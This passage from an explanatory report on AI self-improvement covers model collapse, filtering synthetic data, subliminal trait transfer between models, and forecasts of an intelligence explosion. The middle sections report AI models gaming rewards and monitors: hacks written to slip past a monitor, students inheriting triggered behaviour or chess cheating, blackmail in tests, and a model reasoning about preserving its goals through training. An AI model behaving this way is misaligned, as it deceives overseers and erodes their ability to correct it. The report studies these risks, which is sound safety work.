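which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645, times E. The n-th batch makes up only 1/n of the accumulated data, so its noise moves the result 1/n as far. Errors are squared, which turns 1/n into 1/n². After 100 generations, the error is 100 times E with replacement but only 1.63 times E with accumulation. If each generation instead trains on a growing dataset written entirely by its predecessor, the error is about 5.2 times E and keeps rising slowly.

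*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) argues that the same limit on the damage applies well beyond linear regression. In this theory the synthetic data still increases the error, so a developer who could recognise it would do better to delete it, which would return the error to E.

Accumulation also protects common cases better than rare ones. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested it on pictures of faces, the error still rose slowly, and newly generated faces no longer seemed to have glasses or accessories. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation works under standard assumptions even as the share of real data approaches zero, but it constructs artificial cases in which collapse happens arbitrarily fast.

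### What counts as collapse

Researchers disagree about model collapse partly because they use the term for different things. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. Under some, a model has collapsed if synthetic data makes it any worse, while under others its error must grow without limit or it must lose rare cases. In one experiment with an image generator, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

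Researchers also disagree about whether mixing real data with synthetic data prevents collapse. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) argues that it generally doesn't unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. For example, if 1% of the entries in a dataset of people's heights are synthetic and 2 cm too tall on average, the estimated average height stays about 0.02 cm too high however much data you collect in these proportions. With real data alone, the error would keep shrinking. A small error of this kind can be worth accepting if synthetic data helps in other ways, but the theory shows that a larger mixed dataset won't remove it.

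Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that catastrophic collapse is unlikely because developers keep their old data, filter it and add more. They calculate that, in the simple model with words, it would take trillions of generations to reduce a dataset as large as the public internet to a single word. They expect models to lose some rare cases but don't know how many. Schaeffer also co-wrote the accumulation paper, so this isn't an independent assessment of it, but the argument about old data is hard to dispute.

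*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still warns that a small share of synthetic data can cause collapse and that recovery is then "nearly impossible". That may be true of a model that keeps training on its own output. But a developer that has kept the original data can start again, though repeating a three-month training run would cause a serious delay.

### Filtering with a verifier

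Developers can also check synthetic data before training on it. Programs called proof checkers test whether every step of a mathematical proof follows from the rules, and unit tests run code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. If a model writes 100 solutions and only three pass, the developer can train on those three, which may be better than the model's usual output. The model's output can then improve its successor without a person writing any solutions.

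A filter removes only the faults it checks for. A proof checker can accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem if someone formalized the question incorrectly. Unit tests can also miss serious faults. For example, maintainers would have rejected about half of the SWE-bench solutions that passed the tests. A correct answer may also carry traits of the model that wrote it, and a test of correctness won't detect them.

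A verifier that works well on easy problems can fail on hard ones. Suppose it accepts 95% of correct programs and 5% of incorrect ones. If the model gets 20% of its programs right, 83% of those that pass will be correct. If the model gets only 1% right, 16% of those that pass will be correct, and the developer would be training the next model mostly on incorrect programs.

Repeated filtering can make this worse. In the basic theory, each round multiplies the share of every kind of program by the rate at which the verifier accepts it. Suppose correct programs pass 95% of the time, but incorrect programs that use a certain trick always pass. Even if correct programs outnumber those using the trick 50 to 1 at first, after 100 rounds the programs using the trick will be more than three times as common. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses this problem for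 linear regression. Filtering with an imperfect verifier can improve the next model in the short term, depending on the verifier's bias and strictness and the amount of synthetic data.

*When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) tested several filters on models that write code. In each round, a model wrote programs, a filter selected 5,000 of them and the model trained on the selection. Some filters were independent of the model, such as checking whether a program compiled, while others relied on the model's judgement of its own work. With every filter, the model ended up worse than it started. Programs that passed the independent checks still ran, but increasingly did the wrong thing. When the model graded its own programs, its grades rose while its scores on coding benchmarks fell.

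These results don't show that filtering by good tests fails, because a program can compile without solving the problem. The models were also small and trained on no new human code. But the self-grading result is a warning for companies where AI both writes and reviews much of the code. If the reviewer misses the same errors that the writer makes, training on code that passed review will reinforce them.

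### How much rewritten text helps

In most of the collapse experiments, models generated more text like their training data. Developers more often have a model rewrite an existing document more clearly or turn it into questions and answers, so the facts still come from the original.

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) compared such methods by training over 1,000 models. With large amounts of data, models trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on web text. Newly generated "textbooks" did worse alone, and even mixtures containing them could raise the loss, especially with little data. The models had at most 3 billion parameters. They trained on only one generation of synthetic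 data, so the study can't rule out damage that builds up over several generations.

Text rewritten by a model with 70 billion parameters was also no better than text rewritten by one with 8 billion, and sometimes worse. This matters for self-sustaining acceleration because it suggests that better models won't automatically produce more useful rewritten text.

The speed-up also leaves out the cost of rewriting. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, included it with the formula

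C = 6ND + 4MRD

where C is the total number of operations, N and M are the numbers of parameters in the new model and the rewriter, D is the number of training tokens and R is the share that the rewriter produced. If the two models are equally large and all the text is rewritten, compute rises by two thirds. But for their largest model, with 22 billion parameters, they used a rewriter with only 1.7 billion. Rewriting 32% of the text then added less than 2% to the cost of training.

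At that scale, 32% was the best of the four shares they tried, as their formula had predicted from much smaller runs. The best share was under 10% for the smallest budgets. The new model used only about a tenth of the rewriter's training compute but predicted text better than the rewriter on 10 of 16 sources, so a model can learn from a weaker one and still surpass it.

The gain over ordinary text was very uneven. About a third of the average improvement came from one source, a collection of computer code. The rewriter had trained on much more code than the new model's web text contained, so it was probably passing on what it had learned from programs written by people. The improvement was only about 1% on Wikipedia text, and there was none on one large set of web pages.

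Rewriting can help even when the rewriter is no better informed than the new model. In another experiment, Roberts and colleagues trained both on the same 5 billion tokens of web text. The rewriter also trained on 1,000 documents rewritten by a stronger model, to learn the task. Training on the original text more than about three times made a 3-billion-parameter model worse, but adding rewritten versions let it keep improving. This is probably because different wordings make it harder to memorise sentences without learning what they mean. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) found a similar benefit, with rewriting providing up to 5.2 times as many effective tokens as repeating the data.

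Some models do well when trained only on synthetic text. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a dataset of almost 80 billion tokens that language models wrote from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. A 600-million-parameter model trained on this dataset came within 4.7 points of a similar-sized Qwen model on multiple-choice tests, using a small fraction as much training data. It did much worse on questions that required broad knowledge of the web, which the articles didn't cover. The models that wrote the text had themselves learned from ordinary data, so the result doesn't show that developers could have done without ordinary data.

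### When models need new data

Earlier models save the most time when the information already exists in a form that is hard to learn from, or when a computer can check new answers with little computation. Large data centres are scarce, but rewriting doesn't need one. Each document is a separate job, so a developer can spread the work over small sites and finish it before the main training run. Chips used for rewriting can't be used for experiments at the same time, but a small rewriting model needs few of them.

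Rewriting can't supply a fact that is missing from both the original text and the rewriter. A model can't work out from old documents how a new drug affects patients or how much friction a new gripper has, so somebody has to measure these things. A fleet of cars may have to drive millions of miles to record one example of a rare traffic situation. A simulator can then produce thousands of variations on it, but finding out which of them actually happen may take many more miles of driving.

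Developers also need fresh human data for testing. If an earlier model writes both the training text and the test, a successor can get a high score by repeating its predecessor's mistakes. Even with a good test, an average score can hide a loss of rare skills. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) found that training on accumulated synthetic data could improve what a model already did well while weakening its other skills. Adding examples aimed at the weak skills might fix this, but adding more data of the same kind won't.

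Finding a loss of rare cases early would save more time than repairing it after a large training run. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) proposes a way to forecast from one generation how likely later ones are to lose rare cases. If this works for large language models, developers could decide how much new data to collect without first training several generations.

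## Traits and training mistakes passed from one model to the next

A model trained on synthetic data can lose rare words and skills, and it can pick up the habits of the model that wrote the data. A badly designed reward can also spread habits, and a bug in training code can affect every model that a company trains with it. An inherited fault is harder to notice than a crashed training run, and the company may build several more models before finding it.

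### A preference for owls in lists of numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues told OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the "teacher", to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained another copy of the same model, the "student", on those numbers. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time. Control students, whose teacher had no favourite, named that animal or tree 12% of the time, so training on numbers alone can't explain the preference. Cloud and colleagues called this transfer of preferences subliminal learning.

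*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) follows the same steps with smaller models. The teacher gets an instruction such as "You love cats" and continues lists of numbers. The researchers delete every answer that visibly refers to cats and train the student on 10,000 of the remaining answers. They then ask the student, which never gets the instruction, 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

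Cloud and colleagues found the same effect when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers. When they used a misaligned teacher, the student gave harmful answers even though they had removed all numbers with negative associations, since a filter can't remove examples that look no different from harmless ones.

### Why it helps to start from the same model

In a toy example, the teacher and student start as identical models with two parameters, a and b, both set to 0. Each model's answer to a number question is a + b, and its liking for owls is a. Training the teacher to like owls raises its a to 1, which also changes its number answer from 0 to 1. The student then learns to give 1 as its number answer. Ordinary training raises both of its parameters equally, to 0.5, so the student gets half of the teacher's liking for owls without any training on owls. If the student were a different model,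 its liking for owls might be a − b, and the same training would leave it at 0.

Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version. Let Δ be a small change to the teacher's parameters, and let J describe how much each parameter affects the outputs on the training prompts. If the student starts from the same parameters, its first training step is proportional to JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

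Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|²

which is never negative, so training on any prompts moves the student towards the teacher or not at all. But the proof covers only small changes and doesn't show which traits will pass to the student.

In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to Qwen, a Chinese model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested more combinations, using small open models and many different training settings. They counted how often a student named the animal with a higher probability than every control student did:

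| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 points |

Even the last two rows have far more successes than chance would produce, so the effect doesn't require a shared starting model. But sharing one makes the effect much stronger and more reliable.

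Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched how often the teacher used each number. Between 40% and 92% of the effect remained in one family of models, and between 5% and 36% in another. Part of the signal is therefore how often the teacher writes each number, which nobody could notice by reading a single list.

If a developer trains every model from new random parameters, each model should inherit much less in this way. But successive releases can share a starting model. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by scaling up GLM-5.2's fine-tuning recipe, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so the two may well share a starting model. Chan and colleagues suggest improving the same model repeatedly to avoid long training runs. This would save time, but it would also keep the conditions under which hidden traits pass on most easily.

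### More complex traits

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a teacher model can pass on a new skill, which, unlike a liking for owls, can't be produced with a one-line instruction. The researchers trained the teacher to count letters, which its original model did badly. The teacher then answered 11,000 ordinary requests, and the researchers removed everything related to counting letters or spelling. Training a student model on the remaining answers raised its letter-counting accuracy from 27% to 44%. A control student trained on the original model's answers didn't improve. When the researchers trained only the attention layers of both teacher and student, the student reached 60%.

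Another teacher was trained to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student trained only on that teacher's number lists answered 23.5% of such prompts in French, and none of those with male names. This kind of fault is hard to find because the model behaves normally until a prompt contains the trigger. In a third experiment, the teacher cheated in every game of chess against a computer opponent. Its student, also trained on numbers, tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model.

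In the French and chess experiments, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for up to 32 possible next tokens, which contain much more information than the text alone. In the hardest test, the student had to imitate a random neural network it had never encountered. It partly succeeded when trained on the probabilities, but learned only the format of the answers when trained on text alone. The effects are therefore likely to be weaker when developers train on ordinary synthetic text.

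Nief, Fu and colleagues argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that the effect is too fragile to pass on traits reliably. LoRA saves computing resources by leaving a model's original parameters unchanged and training a small set of new ones. The effect was strongest when this set was of intermediate size and disappeared when the researchers trained the whole model. However, Tang and colleagues found the effect after training the whole of a much smaller model, so "artifact" is probably too strong.

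Transfer also depended heavily on the prompt. With the same standard prompt in training and testing, one of Nief and colleagues' students named the wolf as its favourite animal 50% of the time. Without that prompt in the test, the figure was 13%, not far above the original 9%. This dependence makes accidental transfer less likely to affect users, but a developer who tests with the wrong prompt could miss an inherited trait.

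### How OpenAI's models came to mention goblins

OpenAI's models picked up a more visible habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins, which OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces to a training reward. In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began looking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked the team to check for those too. Since the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers, and "gremlin" 52%. This didn't seem alarming at the time, but mentions of the creatures became much more frequent with GPT-5.4 a few months later.

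OpenAI then found that most of the mentions of goblins were in responses to users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. These responses made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions, so mentions were about 78 times as common per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's responses. The personality's instructions asked for playful language but didn't mention goblins.

To find the cause, OpenAI used its coding agent Codex to compare answers generated during reinforcement learning. It compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for answers with these words, so training made the model use them more and more.

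OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of goblins without those instructions rose by nearly the same proportion. Developers also reuse a model's answers as examples in later training. If those answers mention goblins, the next round of training makes such mentions more likely, even if nobody still rewards them. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the examples it had used to train GPT-5.5, along with unusually frequent mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. The published figures don't show how much the reused answers added to the spread.

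In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also stopped using the reward and removed examples with creature words from its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI added an instruction, which appeared twice, for Codex not to mention such creatures unless this was "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", as Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports.

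Mentions of goblins are about as easy to search for as a fault can be. Even so, someone had to look at examples to learn that most mentions of frogs were legitimate, and the personality was retired four months after the first measurement. A habit such as agreeing too readily with users would be much harder to filter out because no single word identifies it.

### One error in three Anthropic models

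Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer. Developers read it for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to cheat on a test. If the reward depends on the chain of thought, a model can learn to leave the plan out and cheat anyway. Anthropic therefore generally tries to keep the chain of thought away from the code that calculates rewards.

According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a technical error gave the reward code access to the model's chain of thought in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The error affected tasks that involved using a computer's graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. It had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

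Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed the models, but considers it plausible that it affected their ability to reason in hidden ways or keep secrets. In one test, a model has to complete a side task without a monitor noticing. Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of attempts with long chains of thought, compared with roughly 0% for earlier models. But Mythos Preview is also much more capable in general, so this isn't good evidence that the error was responsible.

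Correcting the code may not remove the effect from later models. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts written by earlier Claude models, which had learned from older ones. Some of the oldest had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. If a model learned to conceal something because of the recent error, its successors could learn to do the same from its transcripts.

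Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT means chain of thought) describes a similar, earlier mistake by Anthropic that affected less than 0.01% of samples in the training of Opus 4.6, mostly near the end. The post argues that Anthropic should have changed its procedures after noticing it.

OpenAI has made the same kind of mistake. It built a system to search old training runs for rewards that depended on the chain of thought, and found several affected models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the attempts. OpenAI concluded that this probably had no substantial effect. Redwood Research mostly agrees in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, but points out that a model could have stopped mentioning rare misaligned goals without changing OpenAI's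 measurements.

A model's reasoning about its training could also affect what it passes on. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, a post from the safety laboratory Apollo Research, Højmark and Newman (2026) found that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions might shape later models. It appeared to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, but a model with bad goals could protect those in the same way.

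### How faults can accumulate

A simple model shows when inherited faults become a growing problem. Suppose a model generation has F faults. Checks remove a share c of them before they reach the next generation, each survivor turns into a faults there, and n new faults appear. The next generation then has

F′ = a(1 − c)F + n

If survivors don't multiply, a is 1, and the number of faults settles at n/c. With ten new faults per generation and checks that remove half, it settles at 20. If a is above 1, the number grows without limit whenever a(1 − c) is at least 1. One fault can multiply if, for example, a model with a bad habit writes examples for several kinds of task. With n = 10 and no faults at the start, the number is:

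| Copies per surviving fault (a) | Share removed (c) | After 5 generations | After 10 generations | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 1 | 50% | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 20% | 34 | 45 | 50 |
| 2 | 90% | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 50% | 50 | 100 | no limit |
| 2 | 40% | 74 | 260 | no limit |

The share removed also depends on how long the checks have to work, so faster development can turn a stable number of faults into a growing one unless checking speeds up too. Suppose the checks find half of the remaining faults every three months, and a is 2. If a generation lasts six months, they remove 75%, and the number of faults settles at 20. If AI shortens a generation to two months and the checks don't get faster, they remove only 37%, and the number keeps growing.

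An average removal rate can also be misleading. Suppose that five of the ten new faults are easy to remove and five are hard, and that checks remove 90% of the easy ones but only 10% of the hard ones. With a = 1, the number of faults settles at about 56, of which 50 are hard. Using the average removal rate for an even mixture, 50%, would give only 20. After several generations, a developer's models might have few of the faults its checks were designed for but many that it has never noticed.

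Nobody has measured a, c or n for a real series of models. A harmless verbal tic and a tendency to sabotage research would also each count as one fault, although the sabotage is more serious.

### What it costs to find and undo a fault

OpenAI and Anthropic released the affected models, so these faults probably didn't slow development much. Faults that are too serious to ignore can slow it much more. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that, after a different security problem, the company paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments on unreleased models for several weeks while it built a monitor for them. Some environments remained paused until people could review them.

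A small amount of checking before training can prevent a lot of repair work. Redwood Research estimates that someone could have noticed the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 within a few hours, and that a process to catch such errors before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build. If 8% of episodes are faulty, a random sample of 100 has only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of missing them all. But the earlier error affected fewer than 1 in 10,000 samples, so the same check would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it.

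Automated tests can check far more episodes than people can. For example, a test can change the chain of thought in a recorded attempt, keep everything else the same, and measure whether the reward changes. AI agents could write these tests quickly, and running them would take far less compute than training a model.

Finding out what a fault did to a model takes longer. The clearest method is to repeat the training without the fault and compare the two models. Redwood Research reports that OpenAI did this for GPT-5.4 Instant but not for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Repeating the training takes up chips that developers could have used to test new ideas.

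Removing the fault can take even longer. Claude models sometimes resorted to blackmail in tests, and Anthropic needed several months to develop training data that reduced this. Training the models directly on the test scenarios might have taught them to behave well only in those scenarios. If Anthropic had found the problem in an old model's transcripts, it would also have had to decide which later models and datasets to fix.

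Developers want some behaviour to carry over from one model to the next. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behaviour developers choose for current models could strongly influence later, more powerful ones. That would save developers from teaching the same good behaviour again, but it would also make early mistakes harder to correct.

### When AI reviewers have the same blind spots

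Developers can ask other AI models to look for faults, which might make checking as fast as development, but Chan and colleagues describe reliable oversight by AI systems as an unsolved problem. A reviewer helps less if it comes from the same line of models as the system it reviews, because it may have inherited the same fault.

Suppose there are 1,000 faults and each AI reviewer misses 200. If two reviewers make independent mistakes, only about 40 faults get past both. But if 100 of each reviewer's 200 misses are faults that every copy of the model overlooks, two reviewers miss about 111, and ten still miss 100. In the model of accumulating faults, c is zero for those 100, so new faults of the same kind accumulate in every generation however many reviewers the company adds.

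Anthropic tested a key component of its training monitor on realistic reward hacks, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. It detected about 90% of these hacks often enough to rate them as a severe problem. The hacks it missed included one in which a model states a wrong answer so confidently that the grading model accepts it, so two AI checks failed on the same kind of mistake.

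Anthropic also asked Mythos Preview to rewrite hacks that the monitor had caught so that they would be harder to detect. After a single attempt, none fell below the threshold for a severe problem. When the model could read the monitor's reasoning and try up to 50 versions, about 40% did. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically hard because it doesn't train its models against the monitor. But a developer that keeps adjusting its models until a monitor stops flagging them could produce the same result by accident.

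Using a model from another company as the reviewer may help, though both models may have learned from much of the same web text. Human reviewers have different blind spots, but at Anthropic they already have trouble keeping up with the code. AI helps most with checks that don't depend on its judgement. Codex could compare the scores of answers with and without goblins even if it had picked up the habit itself, but OpenAI ran that comparison only after people noticed too many goblins.

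## Cotra and Naam: two forecasts that treat these limits differently

In autumn 2026, two writers reached very different conclusions about how strongly better AI and faster research reinforce each other. In September, the futurist Naam (2026) estimated in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* that this feedback would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. In November, Cotra argued that a simple extrapolation of Anthropic's acceleration leads to superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at almost all thinking) within a year.

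### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra starts from METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, and from her own estimate that its researchers now work about 10 times as fast. They use that speed to build better models, which should make them faster still. Cotra calls this a reasonable default expectation, and she describes the one-year result as naive because it extends the recent trend without accounting for what might interrupt it. Her figure of 10 is also very uncertain, and she hasn't seen the unredacted report.

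The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts within a week of METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if developers don't deliberately slow down. This means AI good enough that a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than only the world's best human team. Before the report, even the group's most bullish member gave this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

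One objection is that Anthropic may also have given its researchers more chips. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but experiments use compute too, and a company whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to buy more of it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, calculates that counting growth in compute for experiments reduces AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half. If this compute had doubled relative to its old trend, Cotra's initial labour uplift of 4 to 9 would also fall, to between 2 and 4.5, a range that includes Kwa's estimate of 2.5.

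The step from automated AI research to superintelligence is also uncertain. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR studied only AI research. An AI that outperforms every AI researcher might still need data from other fields to outperform chemists or surgeons, and collecting that data could take a long time. Faster progress at Anthropic is no reason for someone who already expected such a delay to change their mind.

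### Naam's case against an explosion

Naam agrees that AI is helping to improve itself, and he expects "incredibly rapid" progress by the standards of almost any other technology. But he argues that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, that impressive AI results bring sharply diminishing returns, and that keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources. Developers may need better AI just to keep progress from slowing.

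Cotra also believes that ideas are getting harder to find, and she raised her estimate of the labour uplift for that reason. She and Naam differ on how AI's help compares with the growing difficulty. Naam estimates the strength of the feedback at about 0.1 to 0.2, on a scale where 1 means each improvement leads to another of the same size, which is just enough for the feedback to sustain itself. In a simple loop with a strength of 0.2, a 1% improvement leads to a further 0.2%, then 0.04%, and so on, for a total of 1.25%.

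Naam also argued that there were no signs of acceleration. This is now the weakest part of his case, because less than six weeks later METR reported that the pace of Anthropic's progress had probably doubled. According to Mowshowitz, METR also saw no diminishing returns strong enough to prevent further acceleration. But the pace may not double again, so Naam could still be right that the feedback is too weak to sustain itself. He acknowledges that he might be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and he wants better data.

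*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, co-written by METR researchers, lists several reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out, including shortages of data and compute, and AI skills that help with AI research but little else. It doesn't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and it can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The most uncertain part of its model is how much improvements in AI systems speed up the discovery of better algorithms.

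### Measuring the returns to research

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains the question with an example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, so progress is slowing down. If it takes only three papers, they need a month and a half, so progress is speeding up. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but in the second the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty.

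Economists describe the same race with an equation. If A is the efficiency of AI software and F is research effort, then

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

where θ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects the search for new ideas. If φ is below 1, each further 1% improvement is harder to find than the last. The exponent λ describes how output rises with effort. If λ is 0.75, twice the effort produces only 1.68 times the output, for example because some researchers duplicate each other's work.

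Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips and that only labour matters. Doubling A then doubles the number of AI researchers, so F grows in proportion to A. Progress speeds up if φ + λ is greater than 1. Where φ is below 1, this is the same as saying that r is greater than 1, where

r = λ/(1 − φ)

This r is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. Naam's estimate of 0.1 to 0.2 isn't directly comparable with r, because he uses data on today's models, while r describes research after full automation.

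Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who estimated r from the history of three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, which would be enough for an explosion. But in two of the three subfields, the 90% interval extends below 1.

Chan and colleagues used the averages from these estimates, λ = 1.40 and 1 − φ = 1.01, to project software progress after full automation. Each doubling of software efficiency would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, roughly the recent doubling time, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months. This assumes that r stays the same and that no other bottleneck appears.

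The 17-month figure depends on more than r. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes output 2.6 times as large, whereas Whitfill and Wu assume that λ can't exceed 1 because research is hard to divide among more people. Halving both λ and 1 − φ leaves r unchanged but lengthens the tenfold speed-up from 17 months to about 32. But full automation would suddenly provide a much larger workforce. Forethought roughly guesses that this would shorten the first doubling to a month or two, which would make the whole process much faster.

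### What happens if compute stays fixed

Suppose that φ is 0.5 and λ is 0.75, so r is 1.5. Without a compute limit, each doubling of software efficiency takes 16% less time than the last. Now suppose that compute for experiments stays fixed and carries half the weight in research effort, with an elasticity of substitution σ of 1. Doubling the number of AI researchers then raises effort by only 41%, and each doubling of efficiency takes about 9% longer than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months in both cases, the results are:

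| Doubling | No compute limit | Fixed compute |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Fifth | 2.3 months | 6.4 months |
| Tenth | 0.9 months | 9.8 months |
| All ten together | 23 months | 69 months |

Whitfill and Wu worked out the general conditions for progress to keep accelerating on a fixed number of chips. With γ as the weight on compute, they are:

| Elasticity σ | Condition | In the example |
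|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | 1.25, so progress accelerates |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 | 0.875, so progress slows |
| Below 1 | φ > 1 | 0.5, so progress slows |

The last condition is very demanding, because if φ were above 1, even a constant number of human researchers would eventually produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. But these conditions describe the long run. If σ is only slightly below 1, AI labour can grow a great deal before the shortage of chips stops further growth from helping.

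The estimates of r may already include some of the benefit of growing compute. Chan and colleagues warn that the number of researchers and compute grew together in the past, so some of the progress that Ho and Whitfill attributed to research effort may have come from more chips. If both had grown at the same rate and σ is 1, the correction is to multiply r by labour's weight. With Kwa's weight of 0.55, the range of 1.2–1.9 becomes 0.66–1.05, and only the highest estimate is still above 1. Compute grew faster than the number of researchers, so the correction should probably be larger. Forethought also lowered its best guess for r from 1–4 to 0.5–2 to allow for fixed hardware.

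This supports Naam's view that the feedback can't sustain itself without more chips, but progress could still be very fast. Forethought calculates that with an r of 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, software would become about 30 times as efficient in just under a year before slowing down.

In reality, the leading companies keep adding chips. Suppose that, in the example with σ = 1, a company triples its research compute every year, including the chips that run its AI researchers. The doubling time would then fall over several years towards about 1.3 months and stay there, rather than getting longer. So a loop too weak to sustain itself can still multiply the effect of new chips, and the resulting growth would look much like the start of an explosion.

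METR's report doesn't show which of these is happening. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, says that a doubling of the pace through extra labour rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, but that compute could become a serious limit later. He raised his estimate of how soon AI will automate AI research much more than his estimate of how likely an explosion is after that. If Tadepalli is right that extra chips caused much of the speed-up, the case against even the strongest bottleneck claims is weaker.

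### Making many improvements work together

In *Lossy self-improvement* (March 2026), the AI researcher Lambert gives a reason to expect slower progress that doesn't depend on a shortage of chips. A runaway loop requires that models can keep improving their successors, that the gains get larger, and that the process doesn't lose efficiency. Lambert expects models to become central to AI development but thinks friction will undermine all three assumptions. He argues that a company gets more repetition and waste as it uses more agents and compute on a problem. He expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential.

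Agents are good at improving a single number, such as the prediction error of a small model. Naam argues that the best researchers make many ideas work together without damaging the model's other abilities. Suppose agents find 20 changes that each improve one skill, and each has a 5% chance of harming another. The chance that all 20 are harmless is only 36%, so somebody has to test the combination and find out which changes caused any harm. As models become more complex, this work could grow faster than the number of useful changes. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), a follow-up about large groups of agents working in parallel, Naam also doubts that adding agents will bring dramatic gains.

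In the equation, duplicated work lowers λ. Some of the loss Lambert describes may be temporary, since agents could learn to coordinate better and to check changes for side effects. But he also thinks agents will struggle because good research has too many goals for any single score to capture.

ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, tested how much a related assumption matters by changing the AI Futures Project's model. In the original, AI's research judgement improves by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, where a standard deviation measures how much human researchers typically differ. The new version keeps that rate for predicting whether a small experiment will work at a larger scale. For judging whether a higher score reflects something useful, which is harder to check, it uses a rate of 0.5. This one change moves the predicted arrival of AI that outperforms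 top experts at virtually all thinking tasks from June 2027 to February 2029.

Both dates come from a model with many other uncertain assumptions, so the 20-month difference between them is more informative than either date. Cotra's extrapolation depends on AI continuing to improve at the parts of research that are hard to score. Naam and Lambert have good reason to doubt this, but nobody has measured well how fast AI is improving at them.

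### Training runs and deliberate delays

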